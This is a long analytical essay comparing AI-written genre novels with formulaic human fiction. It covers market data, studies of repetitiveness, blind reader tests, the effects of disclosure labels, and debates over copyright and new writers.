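| Fantasy and horror | 6% | +35% |
| Sports romance | 13% | -19% |
| General romance | 16% | -8% |
| Science fiction and adventure | 16% | -4% |
| Fantasy and adventure romance | 20% | -36% |
| General fiction | 22% | -38% |
| Crime romance | 24% | -35% |
| Mystery and thrillers | 34% | -37% |

Earnings from human-written novels fell by more than a third in the four groups where AI novels had taken at least a fifth of the top places, and fell much less or not at all in the others. Dilution would produce this pattern, but there are only eight groups, and causation could run the other way. If readers lost interest in human-written thrillers for some other reason, AI thrillers could reach the top 25 more easily. Fantasy may also simply have become more popular.

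Chakrabarty and colleagues found a similar pattern month by month. As AI novels rose from almost none to about 25% of a genre's new releases, human novels' share of the top 25 places fell from 88% to 63%. This adds less than it seems to, because that share would fall by about as much if AI novels reached the top 25 in proportion to their numbers.

Any dilution had not driven established authors away by the end of 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had published before 2023 were releasing more books than before, and that their output without AI text was stable. That is reassuring for readers, but the authors may be working just as hard for less money. Holloway reports that the self-published author Jess Michaels told the *New York Times* her sales had dropped sharply as ChatGPT improved, but one author's sales can fall for many reasons.

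The earnings figures also have a weakness that particularly affects genre fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, but their data don't separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited loans, which pay by the page. Suppose a reader borrows a $4.99 novel and gives up after 20 pages. At half a cent a page, the author earns ten cents, but if the sales data count the loan as a copy, the study records $4.99.

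Human novels have the smallest lead over AI novels in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited books. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author, so AI novels may do well in those genres because people open them, whether or not they finish them. Amazon knows how many pages of each book subscribers read, but neither team had those figures.

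## Are AI-written books more formulaic than the human books they compete with?

Sales and ratings show how many people read AI books, but not whether those books are more alike than earlier human-written ones. If they are, the baseline argument doesn't account for a change that matters to readers, even if the share of weak books stays the same.

Several research teams compared AI fiction with human fiction in 2025 and 2026. AI stories are clearly more repetitive than human ones when the prompts are short or identical, but the evidence is mixed for more elaborate prompts. Few of the studies used cheap genre fiction for comparison. In the one that tested novels from the same market, the gap between AI and human books was small.

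### Measuring how alike a group of books is

Self-similarity is the average similarity of all the pairs of texts in a group. To calculate it, a program turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content and style get similar lists. It then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions and close to 0 if the lists have little in common.

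Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In an invented example, the first number measures how much crime a novel contains and the second how much romance. Novel A is (3, 4), novel B is (4, 3) and novel C, which is all crime, is (5, 0). Each list has a length of 5, since √(3² + 4²) = √(5² + 0²) = 5.

- A and B: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96
- A and C: (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.60
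- B and C: (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.80

The group's self-similarity is the average of the three scores, 0.79. In a real embedding, no single number stands for anything as clear as crime, so we can tell from a high score that two mysteries are alike, but not whether they share a plot, a setting or a tone.

### One-line prompts and invented authors

Matthew Wilkens of Cornell University used this measure in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* to compare AI chapters with human novels from 2001 to 2021. He produced the AI chapters in two ways, one of which was a one-line prompt asking for the first chapter of a literary, science fiction or mystery novel.

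The detailed prompt, which he used only with OpenAI's GPT-5, told the model to write as an expert novelist and plan the story and characters first. It also included a biography of an invented author, which GPT-5 had written by loosely disguising a real novelist. The biography modelled on Ian McEwan, for example, describes a writer born in Portsmouth in 1950 to a military family, who became known in the 1970s for psychologically intense stories. The experiment's 3,800 chapters cost about $200 in total, or roughly five cents each.

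The table gives the self-similarity of each group, with GPT-5 as the author of all the AI chapters.

| Genre | Human novels | AI chapters, one-line prompt | AI chapters, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-listed fiction | 0.635 | 0.682 | 0.580 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.601 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.610 |

The AI chapters were more alike than the human novels in every genre when written from the one-line prompt, but less alike when written from the detailed prompt. For mysteries, changing the prompt made a difference of 0.047, almost five times the 0.010 gap between the human novels and the AI chapters from the one-line prompt.

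Human romances scored 0.604 for self-similarity, making them more varied than the prize-listed novels and about as varied as the AI science fiction written from detailed prompts. Low self-similarity is not a measure of literary prestige or quality.

Detailed prompts made the AI chapters more varied and closer to human fiction, but still noticeably different from it. Human mysteries had an average similarity of 0.647 with one another. When Wilkens compared the AI mysteries with the human ones, those from detailed prompts scored 0.564 and those from one-line prompts scored 0.486.

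The comparison also favours AI in one respect, because it sets single AI chapters against whole human novels. Wilkens averaged the embeddings of long sections of each human novel to get one embedding for the book. Averaging reduces variation, just as the average heights of school classes vary less than the heights of individual children, so whole novels will tend to look more alike than single chapters would. He checked that a novel's opening closely resembles the whole book, but that doesn't remove the effect of averaging.

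The chapters from one-line prompts were more alike than the human novels despite this advantage, so that result is fairly safe. The result for detailed prompts is less certain. Some of the variety in those chapters also came from real authors, because the literary prompts drew on 233 biographies, each modelled on a different one. Someone who publishes 200 romances a year could use the same method, but we don't know whether anyone does.

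Wilkens didn't test AI romances or any AI books for sale, and he relied on one measure of similarity. His experiment shows that GPT-5 can produce varied openings if someone asks for them, but not how varied the AI novels on Amazon are.

### The same prompt, many times

Studies that give a model the same prompt repeatedly find much more repetition. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 100 endings to a very short story by Franz Kafka. In Kafka's original, a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give up and turns his back. In 50 of GPT-4's endings, the policeman tells him to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. Sixteen endings mention a bakery, and none of the 100 resembles Kafka's. Any one of them might seem reasonable, and a reader would notice the repetition only after seeing several.

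Xu and colleagues also measured how predictable the events in a story are. They cut each story into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point. GPT-4 checked how many of these contained an event like the one in the segment. The basic score is the negative logarithm of that share, so rarer events score higher. An event found in 10 of 20 continuations scores -ln(0.5), or 0.7, and one found in a single continuation scores -ln(0.05), or 3.0. The full score averages these figures and gives more weight to repetitions that appear when the model has seen less of the story.

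In one of the human stories, everyone in an apartment building finds a note under the door that reads "DUCK!" The neighbours' puzzled conversation in the corridor scores 3.0. The last neighbour then comes out of a dark room with a note that reads "Goose", and this ending scores 13.8.

The study compared plots by GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 with those of 50 amateur stories from Reddit and 50 summaries of television episodes. The human plots scored much higher. LLaMA-3's plots appeared in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in LLaMA-3's own, so the two models repeated many of the same ideas.

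But the test treats the two sides differently, because it compares both AI and human stories with what an AI would write. A high score for a human story shows that a chatbot is unlikely to come up with the same event, but it doesn't show that another person is unlikely to. If 20 Reddit users had continued the story about the duck, several might have thought of the goose.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) avoided this problem by using two human stories for each prompt. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum and had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write two stories for each. Judges read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar plot.

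When the first story was by AI, the human judges chose another model's story over a human one 91% of the time. When the first story was human, they still chose the AI story 73% of the time, though that figure comes from only 11 comparisons. A much larger automated test gave a similar result, choosing the other human story over an AI one only 31% of the time when the first story was human.

A human story is closer to an AI story than to another human one. Thennal D K and Hatzel think this is because the best models write something like the average of the stories people would write. Similarly, three friends who live at the corners of a triangle are all closer to a café in the middle than to one another. Telling the models to make each new story as different as possible from the earlier ones did little to help.

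These results are good evidence that AI repeats itself more than people do when both start from the same prompt, but weaker evidence about cheap fiction. The human authors were amateurs writing 200 to 300 words for fun, not six booklets a month for a series like *Tom Shark*, and the sample included only stories that at least 100 readers had voted for.

The conflict with Wilkens's results may be due to differences in how people use the models. Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that the same model produces very different fiction depending on the prompt, settings and workflow. She cites an experiment in which Rettberg and Wigers collected 11,800 stories from one model using a single prompt. In most of them, someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organising community events.

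Elkins also cites a study by Hernandez Brito in which expert prompts changed the conventions in the stories but didn't reliably make the plots seem more diverse. Invented biographies may therefore vary an AI chapter's setting and voice more than its plot. Differences in setting and voice show up easily in an embedding.

### Storytelling habits

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI stories have in common in their construction rather than their word choice. The researchers started with 10,272 published human short stories and had a model work out a writing prompt from each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from these prompts. Another model answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. The table gives some of the largest differences between the human and AI stories.

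| Feature of the story | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions appear mainly as physical sensations | 38% | 81% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The main character's choices resolve the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The main character's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

These habits were consistent enough for a program to tell AI stories from human ones with an F1 score of 0.93, without using any features of style. After Gemini removed clichés and overwritten passages from 278 of its own stories, the program still identified nearly all of them as AI-written.

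The human stories came from anthologies and include literary fiction, science fiction, horror and mysteries. Some are famous, such as Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* and H. P. Lovecraft's "The Call of Cthulhu", which first appeared in a pulp magazine. An anthology editor had judged each one worth reprinting, so the comparison is between ordinary AI stories and some of the best human ones.

Cheap fiction might share several of the habits that separate AI stories from those in the anthologies. Lester Dent's plan for a 6,000-word story called for the hero to escape by his own skill and the ending to explain everything, and it left little room for subplots. Putting a few hundred ordinary pulp stories through the same 304 questions would test this.

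AI seems to have a formula of its own, which only partly matches the pulp writers'. Claude's stories build up less than those from any other source, while Dent told writers to keep the menace growing. And if the program had only learned to tell tidy genre stories from literary ones, it should have made more mistakes with human genre fiction. Russell and colleagues found no significant difference among the six genres they tested, though the program did slightly worse on mysteries.

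*CASPER in the Machine* (2026), a study of characters in AI stories, found that when the prompt names a genre, the models use much the same mix of character types as people who write in that genre. The main exception is that AI characters are more often "closed", meaning their stories are complete when the plot ends.

The human stories in *StoryScope* were also more varied than the AI ones, but how much more depends on the measure. On average, human stories were about a fifth farther from the centre of the human group than AI stories were from the centre of their own model's group. *StoryScope* also ranked every story by its distance from the 25 stories most like it. By that ranking, the average human story was more unusual than 71% of the collection, and the average AI story was more unusual than 49%. The ranking probably exaggerates the difference, because the collection has five AI stories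 for every human one, which makes AI stories more likely to have close neighbours.

The human and AI stories also overlap in how unusual they are. The most unusual 1% of the test stories included 42 by humans and 41 by AI, though humans wrote only a sixth of the test stories.

### Chinese web novels

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, studied Chinese web novels, a kind of human fiction much closer to the dime novel. The novels come out in instalments, and the 100 popular ones in the study run from 100,000 words to more than ten million. The researchers adapted the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp's list of 31 plot events in folktales into a list of 34. In one of these events, the hero gains a "golden finger", web fiction's name for a special power or advantage.

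In short extracts from 60 of the novels, each of six common types of scene had a usual order of events, which at least 60% of the extracts followed. This supports the claim that cheap fiction is formulaic, but less strongly than it seems. A battle scene, for example, usually begins with the setting, continues with a fight and ends in victory or defeat, and it is hard to see how else a battle could go.

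Ma and colleagues gave the same opening text to three Chinese AI models, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and Doubao-pro, and asked each for five continuations. Doubao wrote nearly the same plot every time. After the opening scene, the hero learns of some misfortune and gets new information. He then either loses his memory or gets into a fight. Next, a benefactor or golden finger appears, he responds, and he becomes more powerful. DeepSeek and Qwen varied the order and choice of events more, though all five of DeepSeek's continuations included a victory or defeat.

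Fifteen continuations of one opening are too few to support a general conclusion about AI fiction. The study also has no human continuations for comparison, so we don't know whether five web novelists given the same opening would have written different plots or all sent the hero to find a golden finger. Ma and colleagues say human authors use a wider range of events, but they cite earlier research for this and didn't measure it themselves.

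They also attribute the repetition to the models' failure to understand plot events. In a test on two short passages containing ten types of event, the best models labelled only 36% correctly. But labelling events is a different skill from inventing them, and many novelists have invented plots without knowing Propp's categories of plot event.

### Rare phrases in bestsellers

From their sample of self-published genre fiction on Amazon, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the 200 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text to the 200 highest-earning novels with none. They also included 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards.

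In each novel they looked for rare phrases from existing books. A phrase counted if it had at least five words, appeared in no more than five books indexed by Google Books, and didn't appear anywhere in a very large collection of web pages. One such phrase from the AI novels was "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". They left the tested novels out of the index, so a book couldn't match itself. The table gives the share of words that belong to at least one such phrase, and what that share amounts to in an 80,000-word novel.

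| Novels | Share of words in rare phrases | Words in an 80,000-word novel |
|---|---|---|
| AI bestsellers | 41.6% | 33,280 |
| Self-published human bestsellers | 37.2% | 29,760 |
| Award-listed novels | 19.1% | 15,280 |

The AI bestsellers have more than twice as much of this language as the award-listed novels, a gap of 22.5 percentage points. But human genre bestsellers also have 18.1 points more of it than the award-listed novels, which is four fifths of that gap. Comparing AI novels only with award-listed ones would therefore blame AI for a difference that exists mostly between two kinds of human fiction. The human bestsellers are the right comparison because they sell in the same market, and the AI bestsellers have only 4.4 points more of this language than they do.

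That gap is too consistent to be chance, and it is larger among the most successful books. In the top 50 of each group, the figures are 45.0% for AI novels and 37.7% for human novels. Among the AI bestsellers, a novel that earned ten times as much as another had, on average, 7.6 percentage points more of this language. The human bestsellers showed no clear trend, but the evidence that the link with earnings differs between the two groups is borderline.

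Sharing phrases with earlier books doesn't prove that an AI novel copied them. Two people can independently use the same five words, especially to describe a common experience such as a nervous stomach. Chakrabarty and colleagues state that their measure can't trace a passage to a particular book. They also note that the matching language may not be human-written. If two novelists use the same chatbot and one of their books is in Google's index, a shared phrase may have come from the chatbot both times.

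The test isn't a straightforward measure of formula either. A phrase that appears in 500 books is too common to count, and one that appears in no other book has nothing to match. A novel made up of clichés and a novel in which every sentence is new could therefore both score low. The award-listed novels probably score low because their wording is more original, but the score alone can't establish that.

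### One book, one producer or the whole market

A critic who calls AI books repetitive might mean that one book repeats itself, that one producer's books are all alike, or that different producers' books resemble each other. Each complaint needs different evidence.

There is least evidence about repetition within a book. A 300-word story or a first chapter can't show whether chapter 20 repeats chapter 3. Chakrabarty and colleagues examined whole novels, but they looked for phrases shared with other books. Xu and colleagues found a different weakness in AI stories, which often introduce something surprising and then move quickly to a predictable resolution. It is unclear whether this also happens in an 80,000-word AI novel.

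The best evidence on how much one producer's books resemble each other is a side result of Wilkens's experiment. Chapters that GPT-5 wrote from the same invented biography had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.58 for all the literary chapters from detailed prompts. Wilkens couldn't calculate a figure for human authors because too few had more than one novel on the prize lists. Someone who uses the same prompt for every book under a pen name will probably get very similar books, but Edward Stratemeyer also wanted each Nancy Drew mystery to resemble the last.

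Readers sometimes want this kind of repetition. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved writing fiction. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, and some asked for versions of the same story for months. One user had more than 30 conversations about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage. Some of these users may have been dissatisfied with the results, but Gupta and colleagues think many enjoyed the variations. Romance and detective series have long depended on readers who buy many similar novels, though people who make stories for private use may not want to do the same.

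One repetitive producer has little effect on the average for a whole market. Suppose 1,000 novels have a self-similarity of 0.600, and then 200 of them, all by one producer, become much more alike, averaging 0.710 among themselves. Only 4% of all pairs consist of two books by that producer, so the market figure rises to just 0.604, even though a reader who follows that producer would notice the change at once.

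AI could have a larger effect if many producers rely on the same few models. The German romance publishers plotted their books differently enough for a program to tell them apart. Authors who switch from one chatbot to another may not get that much variety. In *StoryScope*, the average stories of the five models were closer to one another than to the average human story. The judges in the Reddit experiment also found stories by different models more alike than AI and human stories.

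Even so, adding AI books can make a market look more varied, because they differ so much from the human books. In Wilkens's figures for mysteries, the average similarity is 0.647 between two human books, 0.657 between two one-line AI books, and 0.486 between a human book and an AI book. In a large market with equal numbers of each, half the pairs would be mixed, a quarter human and a quarter AI. The overall average would be 0.569, well below the 0.647 for human mysteries alone. A reader who bought only AI mysteries would still get more repetitive books than one who bought only human mysteries.

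## How should an AI-written book be judged against this baseline?

How repetitive an AI mystery seems depends on which novels it is compared with. Two people can agree about every page of an AI novel and still disagree about whether it is good, because they are comparing it with different books.

### One romance, four verdicts

Suppose a chatbot wrote most of a $3.99 romance called *The Harbour Contract*. A widowed harbour master hires a marine surveyor, quarrels with her and slowly learns to trust her. The prose is smooth and the plot makes sense, but every chapter ends with the same kind of wistful remark, and the hero's sister drops out of the story halfway through.

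| Compared with | Likely verdict | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| *Pride and Prejudice* | Much worse | Can AI write a great novel? |
| A current bestselling romance | Competent but forgettable | Should a publisher take it on? |
| The median self-published romance of 2022 | About average, with cleaner prose | Is AI making cheap romance better or worse? |
| The book this reader would otherwise have read | Depends on the reader | Did she gain or lose by reading it? |

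Jockers compares AI fiction with James Joyce's *Ulysses* and Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, which he thinks have lasted because they broke the patterns that a language model reproduces. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to write the next *Ulysses*, but it is too broad a complaint about *The Harbour Contract*, since nearly every human romance would fail the same test. A fair comparison would also use the best AI novel anyone can find, just as Sturgeon wanted critics to judge science fiction by its best work.

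An editor can publish only a few novels, so it makes sense for her to hold a submission to the standard of recent successes. Critics of AI books have less reason to use that standard, because a bestseller has outsold thousands of others and most human novels look weak beside it.

The baseline argument is about ordinary cheap fiction, so the right comparison is the median self-published romance when ranked by quality. In the market study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than a quarter of the novels from 2025 had substantial AI text, so a median from that year would partly compare AI with AI. If AI books were lowering the standard, the median would fall too, and *The Harbour Contract* would still look average. Novels from 2022 or earlier avoid this problem.

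Whether a reader is better off for reading *The Harbour Contract* depends on what she would have read instead. It is a loss for a reader who would have bought a human-written romance and loved it, but perhaps a gain for one who would have reread a book she only half liked.

Sometimes a reader's alternative to an AI-written story is no story at all. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan fiction author who published a chapter every two weeks and discovered that a devoted reader had been putting each one into ChatGPT to get a version of the next. The reader had something to read in the meantime and lost nothing obvious, but the author said "it hurt my chest". Comparing an AI-written story with what the reader would otherwise have read is the right way to judge whether the reader gained, but it doesn't account for the effect on the writer.

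### Blind tests

Readers who don't know who wrote a text have to judge it by the words. The most detailed test of this kind for literary prose is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. It worked like this:

1. The researchers chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.
2. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of one of these authors. The writers got 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen.
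3. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote excerpts from the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further on the author's complete works.
4. Readers saw a human and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation.

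The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 choices. The table shows how often they picked the AI excerpt.

| AI excerpt | Better written: trained writers | Better written: general readers | Closer in style: trained writers | Closer in style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 27% | 57% | 29% | 51% |
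| Fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

The study reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The figure for general readers judging the quality of fine-tuned excerpts is 5.42, which sounds like a preference of more than five to one. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 5.42 is 2.33, and odds of 2.33 to 1 mean 70% against 30%. (The percentages for prompted excerpts come from the same conversion.)

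The result still clearly favors the fine-tuned model. Trained writers strongly preferred human work before the model was fine-tuned on the author's books, and slightly preferred the model's work afterward. General readers preferred the AI prose even without fine-tuning, but they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

The human writers in the contest were talented students imitating famous authors, not the famous authors themselves or romance writers. The experiment shows that AI can beat good literary writers at short imitations, which is more than many critics expected, but it doesn't directly compare AI with cheap fiction. An ordinary pulp passage might be easier to beat, but romance readers may also want things that a judge of literary style doesn't look for. The models date from 2024, so the results for prompting alone may understate what newer models can do.

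The researchers also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared short passages and 54% preferred the AI versions. That result is harder to interpret because, as mleddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?*, Claude chose the human passages that were compared with its own, and some of them aren't especially good. This gave the AI versions an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

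A Villanova University study used whole short stories. 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes three stories by human authors and three versions that AI generated from them, with 1,682 readers. The readers found the AI stories more engaging but thought more highly of work they believed a person had written, according to CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026). Since the AI started from finished human stories, its success is stronger evidence that it can tell a story well than that it can invent one.

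### What a label changes

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested the same texts with and without authorship labels. They took 30 pieces from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people chose which version better fitted the named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney speech.

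People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels therefore shifted their choices by almost 14 percentage points, while GPT-4's share in the unlabelled test was only about five points above an even split.

Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, looked for ways to remove this bias. They ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, changing what people believed about the author while keeping the text the same. Learning that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Presenting the AI as more human, or as a collaborator, didn't reliably reduce the bias.

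In a smaller experiment, reported in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 people read one of two 200-word stories by Claude and found no reliable effect of the label. But the average rating was 4.72 out of 7 when the story was credited to a human and 4.52 when it was credited to Claude, a drop of about 4%. That is close to the larger study's figure, and 254 people are too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. The label had a much bigger effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed about two and a half hours for the human and six minutes for the AI. People who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more.

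Readers who rate a book lower may still buy it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same GPT-4 story. They told half of them that ChatGPT had written it, while the others believed it was by the novelist Jason Brown. Halfway through, they stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to read the end.

Readers who knew the story was AI-written thought it less authentic and more predictable, but the amount they offered differed by only 0.2 cents from what other readers offered. Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so. But everyone was already in the middle of the story when they made their offer, and may have wanted to know how it ended. Someone who sees a labelled cover in an online shop hasn't started the story, and the experiment doesn't show whether she would click on it.

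None of these experiments can settle whether AI books are good. Raj told PsyPost that his study doesn't address the quality of AI writing. The experiments do show that readers who know or suspect a book is AI-written will give it slightly lower star ratings, while blind ratings leave out whether a human wrote the book, which many readers say they care about.

### From a passage to a novel

Most of these texts would fit on one or two pages. That is long enough to show clumsy sentences, but a novel can also fail in ways that no short passage shows. For example, every page of *The Harbour Contract* might pass a blind test even though the hero's sister is still missing at the end.

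Elkins argues that good plots produce events that surprise us when they happen but seem inevitable in hindsight. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive. Romance readers know that the couple will end up together, so the writer has to make it hard to imagine how. A 450-word excerpt can't show this kind of plotting, because it has room for a clue or a revelation but not for the chapters between them. In Elkins's own early experiments, models could reproduce an author's voice for a page or two but couldn't keep a long story coherent.

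Passage length may matter less than expected when judging prose style. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 avid readers to compare human and AI translations of recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. After reading about 8,000 words of each version, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63%). When they later compared passages of about 300 words, they preferred it in 522 of 772 (68%). The percentages are close, but only the short comparisons were numerous enough to rule out chance.

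The quality of the AI translation also varied more within a book, so a single passage could easily come from its best or worst parts. But a translator starts with the author's plot, so this experiment can't show whether AI can construct one.

Someone has to read whole AI novels to find that out. *AutoFiction*, a research platform, has put 41 AI-written books online to collect reviews, comments and reading times, because tests of short texts provide little information about books. Its early feedback is mixed. Until there are results from many readers who finish both human and AI novels, blind tests are decent evidence about AI prose but weak evidence about AI books. They also can't detect repetition that a reader notices only after many novels by the same producer, such as chapters that keep ending with a wistful remark.

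### Two faulty inferences

The history of pulp supports holding human and AI books to the same standard, but it doesn't excuse bad ones. If *The Harbour Contract* is as weak as one of William Wallace Cook's hurried serials from 1894, it is still a weak book. A critic who tolerates a formulaic human romance can't condemn an AI romance merely for using the same formula, but she can consistently condemn both.

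People also tolerated pulp for reasons unrelated to the text. Each story earned a writer money, and its cost limited how many were published. An AI novel could match a pulp novel sentence for sentence and have neither advantage.

The argument that AI books are worse than the books they replace because they are formulaic assumes that the replaced books were less formulaic and that this made them better. Both assumptions are doubtful. The bestselling AI novels on Amazon share only slightly more rare phrases with existing books than competing human-written novels do, and the romance readers Janice Radway studied wanted the formula and judged books by what the author did with it. An AI novel also may not replace a book, since its reader might otherwise have watched television.

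A critic can repair the argument by naming a fault and showing that the alternative doesn't have it. For example, if the hero's sister drops out of a novel by mistake, and no character does in the one the reader nearly bought, that is a good reason to prefer the other book. The critic has to read both books to make this comparison.

Some readers now treat formulaic writing as a sign of AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, all non-fiction, and found suspicions of AI in 4.4% of them. Some reviewers had evidence, such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for shallow or generic writing. Two centuries of cheap fiction are a good argument against inferring AI from generic writing, since people have always been able to write that way without it.

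### Readers don't know who wrote the book

Even a perfect record of past quality wouldn't answer a reader who wanted a book by a person and unknowingly bought one by AI.

Selling an AI novel without disclosure exploits readers' belief that a person wrote it. The best reply is that cheap fiction has always misled readers about authorship. Carolyn Keene never existed, and Street & Smith sold new stories under Bertha M. Clay's name for decades. But those names hid which person had written the book, and readers could still safely assume that someone had. These examples do show that buyers never had much protection, which is an argument for better rules at least as much as for keeping things as they are.

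The label experiments suggest why voluntary disclosure won't be enough. Authors who disclose AI use can expect slightly lower ratings, which they could avoid by hiding it. Partial labelling may even help those who hide it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) is about pictures of faces, but it also reviews research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible. If that holds for novels, labelling some books would make shoppers more confident that an unlabelled AI romance was written by a human.

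Detection software can't fully enforce a rule either. Pangram, the program used for the market counts, recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts in the blind test but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Its very low error rates don't apply to text from fine-tuned models, and the counts would miss most novels produced that way.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, interviewed 21 of the writers from the blind test after telling them they had preferred AI excerpts. Many no longer trusted their judgment of good writing. Some decided that writing's value lies in the process and intention behind it, which readers can't see on the page. The writers wanted publishers and platforms to require disclosure. That makes sense on this view, because readers who value the process have to be told about it.

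### The authors didn't agree to it

AI companies trained their models on books without asking the people who wrote them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge noted that Anthropic had acquired at least seven million books from two pirate libraries. The court held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but didn't extend that to the pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 before costs for each of nearly half a million works.

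Defenders of AI can answer that every writer learns from other people's books without permission, and formula writers most of all. Cheap publishers also copied books much more directly, from Edward Lloyd's *Oliver Twiss* to the unpaid American reprints of British novels. But Congress eventually gave foreign authors copyright, so the reprints are a poor precedent for leaving authors unpaid. Chakrabarty and colleagues add that someone has to copy a book before a model can learn from it, whereas a person can just read it.

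A stronger reply is that the objection is to how the model was trained, not to the novel. If a company licensed every book it used, *The Harbour Contract* could come out word for word the same, and the objection would no longer apply. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to change how companies train models, but it isn't evidence that the resulting books are bad, and showing that the books are good wouldn't answer the objection.

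### Where new writers learn

Cheap fiction paid people while they learned to write. Dashiell Hammett and Raymond Chandler both published in *Black Mask* before they were famous, and Mildred Wirt was a young journalist when Edward Stratemeyer hired her. If AI takes over the least demanding work, beginners may lose both the income and the practice.

Judge Vince Chhabria made a similar point in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about Meta training AI on books. He thought readers would stay loyal to someone like Agatha Christie, but that a flood of AI books could stop the next Christie from earning enough to keep writing. He still ruled for Meta because the authors who sued hadn't produced evidence of this harm. Holloway, the news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, also suspects that loyalty protects established names, but he expects that protection to weaken as readers discover new "authors".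 He calls the Amazon findings alarming but "not (yet) the existential crisis one might fear".

New writers found other places to start after dime novels and pulps disappeared, which is somewhat reassuring. AI also gives newcomers a way in. Coral Hart says she has taught more than 1,600 people to produce novels with it, and her own software costs between $80 and $250 a month. Counter Craft is sceptical and suggests that the real money comes from selling such courses.

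The reassurance is weaker than it looks, because the paperbacks and television shows that replaced the pulps still needed writers. Readers who move to AI novels create much less work for writers. A beginner who prompts a chatbot for a fight scene also learns different things from one who writes the scene and hears from an editor why it doesn't work. We don't yet know how many beginners have given up, because the evidence that authors are still publishing covers people who started before 2023.

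### Good books become harder to find

The sheer number of AI books could be a problem even if they are no worse than human ones. The US Copyright Office has warned that a flood of AI books would make it harder for audiences to find an author's work and would add competition for sales. Madeline McIntosh, a former head of Penguin Random House, said in 2025 that publishers' challenge isn't generating more content but "solving the discovery problem".

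There are also fewer professional critics to help readers judge books. Lincoln Michel reports in his newsletter that cuts at *The Washington Post* left the United States with five full-time salaried book critics, down from seven. He expects AI companies to offer software for sorting submissions, and worries that editors will rely more on personal connections to be sure a writer is human.

The best answer to the objection is that few readers search at random, so a million unread novels at the bottom of Amazon's list may not harm them. Michel himself thinks publishers could gain from the flood of books if readers start looking for imprints they trust.

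That works well for readers who are content with established names. It helps new writers less, because a first novel with no ratings looks the same on screen as an AI novel with none.
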